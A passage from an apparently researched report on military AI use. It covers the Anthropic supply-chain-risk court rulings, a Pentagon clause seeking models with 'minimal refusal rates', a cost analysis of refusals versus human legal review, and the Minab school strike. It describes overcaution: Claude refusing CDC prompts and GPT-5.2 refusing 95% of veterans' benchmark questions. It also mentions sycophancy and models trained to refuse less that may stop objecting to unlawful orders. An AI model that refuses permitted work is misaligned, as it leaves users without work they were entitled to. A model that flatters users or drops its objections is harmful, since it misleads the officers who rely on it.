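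The government had appealed the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the August ruling.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation against Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use, and the majority held that a bad motive isn't necessary. It reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks "on more than one occasion", and that the question about the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform.

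The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin was mainly concerned with the installed model, which Anthropic couldn't change, while the appeals court was concerned with its replacements. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report, quotes the majority as writing that the department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

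The replacement matters to an operator because it may refuse different requests, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the biology tests. The department's own tests could catch such a change before staff relied on the new version, if those tests included the requests staff actually make.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court probably would.

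### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon also tried to deal with refusals by the models themselves. The news site The Intercept used a freedom of information lawsuit to obtain a contract document describing "OpenAI Mission Models", which OpenAI would test and refine for national security work. The document defined them as models that "have minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

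OpenAI denies that the signed contract contained this language. It says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and agreed to remove it after the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

Some evidence suggests that the disputed text was final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. OpenAI and the government had signed a separate document on 6 February indicating agreement to a version with the same number. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said the text was not final. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the full contract, and the government blacked out the corresponding passage in a later agreement.

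The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, since OpenAI says the department proposed the clause, though it is poor evidence that OpenAI agreed to it. The Pentagon's wish is easy to understand, given that GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions in the military benchmark. But the clause doesn't specify which requests the model should answer or how few refusals count as minimal. OpenAI could have met it by making the model better at recognising legitimate requests, or by making it answer almost everything.

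### Whether a military model should ever refuse

The case for a model that never refuses is stronger on a closed military network than in public. The military has vetted the users, so improper requests should be rare and most refusals would be wrong. Commanders and lawyers already answer for the legality of an operation. An officer with a deadline could also count on a reply, without keeping another tool ready or guessing which wording the model will accept.

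How much this would give up depends on the other safeguards. In the theory section's example of 10,000 requests, the model wrongly refused about 498 legitimate ones and answered 2.5 of the 50 improper ones. Suppose lawyers check every answer before anyone acts on it and catch 90% of the improper cases, whether or not the model can refuse. Five improper requests would then get through if the model never refused, compared with an expected 0.25 if it refused as in the example. The model would wrongly refuse about 105 legitimate requests for each improper action its refusals prevented.

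If the lawyers are rushed and catch only half of the improper cases, the number of over-refusals for each improper case prevented falls to about 21. Refusals are therefore more useful when human review is weak, but review may well be weak in the same emergencies in which over-refusals do the most harm.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". A model's refusal can stop an unlawful request that nobody else has noticed, but this safeguard seems to work best on the requests people are least likely to miss. In the humanitarian law tests, models refused most of the openly unlawful prompts, which a competent officer should also recognise.

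The Pentagon says it is responsible for judging lawfulness. An official told Albergotti that the department must obey the law whatever Anthropic's policy is. The appeals court's majority similarly wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Amodei has also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

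Khlaaf partly agrees with the Pentagon's principle, and worries that companies can make decisions in war, including decisions about guardrails, that are ultimately a state's obligation. A critic can therefore oppose keeping refusals to a minimum without wanting suppliers to have the final say, because the state could set the rules for refusals and require suppliers to build them in.

Leaving judgments about lawfulness to commanders and lawyers works only if one of them sees the request in time. A staff officer might ask a model for a strike plan and pass it on before a lawyer knows it exists. A refusal by the model would at least interrupt that process.

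A warning might serve the same purpose as a refusal while still giving the officer an answer. A model could answer every request but point out that a target appears to be a hospital or that a stated safety margin is wrong, and a lawyer could later see that the officer had received a warning. Training a model to refuse less could also make it object less, so a buyer who asks for minimal refusals should separately test whether the model still challenges false premises and unlawful orders. Warnings can also become too frequent, as alerts in hospitals have.

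### The school strike at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US airstrike hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that about 120 children were killed.

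The military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Journalists citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

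Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Trump's order to stop using Claude was only a day old, and the military was still in its phase-out period. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. His not knowing is plausible, since Lin found that Anthropic can't see the department's prompts. Maven also contains other software, so even if Maven were confirmed to have made a recommendation, a language model might not have produced it.

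The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

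If the officials quoted in the press are right, Minab was a case of automation bias combined with bad data. An officer who checked a recommendation against the outdated record it was based on would find that the two agreed, as in the theory section's example of a shared faulty report. None of these reports describes sycophancy.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that a human had probably made the final call, but a person can still over-rely on AI by approving its recommendation without checking it. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages out to at least one every 86 seconds. People could have spent longer than that on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some of the list before the war. To establish whether there was over-reliance, the published findings would need to include how long people spent on the school site and what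 they looked at.

A model more willing to refuse might not have saved the school. If the model's data described the site as military, there would have been no reason for it to refuse. Current imagery, or a warning that the record was old, would probably have had a better chance of saving the school.

### Refusals, sycophancy and operational errors

None of these court rulings, contract papers or press reports links a model's refusal or sycophancy to an operational error in military use.

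The clearest refusals in the court record occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. These were probably over-refusals caused by giving specialists a model meant for the general public. The appeals court may have been referring partly to these refusals when it wrote that restrictions had stopped government users' tasks, but it did not identify the tasks or any harm that followed in its summary of the case.

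The appeals court majority also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It described this as a possibility Hegseth had raised, not as something that had happened.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no such error has occurred. The department has little reason to publish its prompts, and its suppliers may not be able to see them. The government had a strong motive to tell the courts about any refusal that had endangered troops, though it might have kept a classified example out of a public case. Sycophancy could go unrecorded even inside the military, because the officer involved might never notice it.
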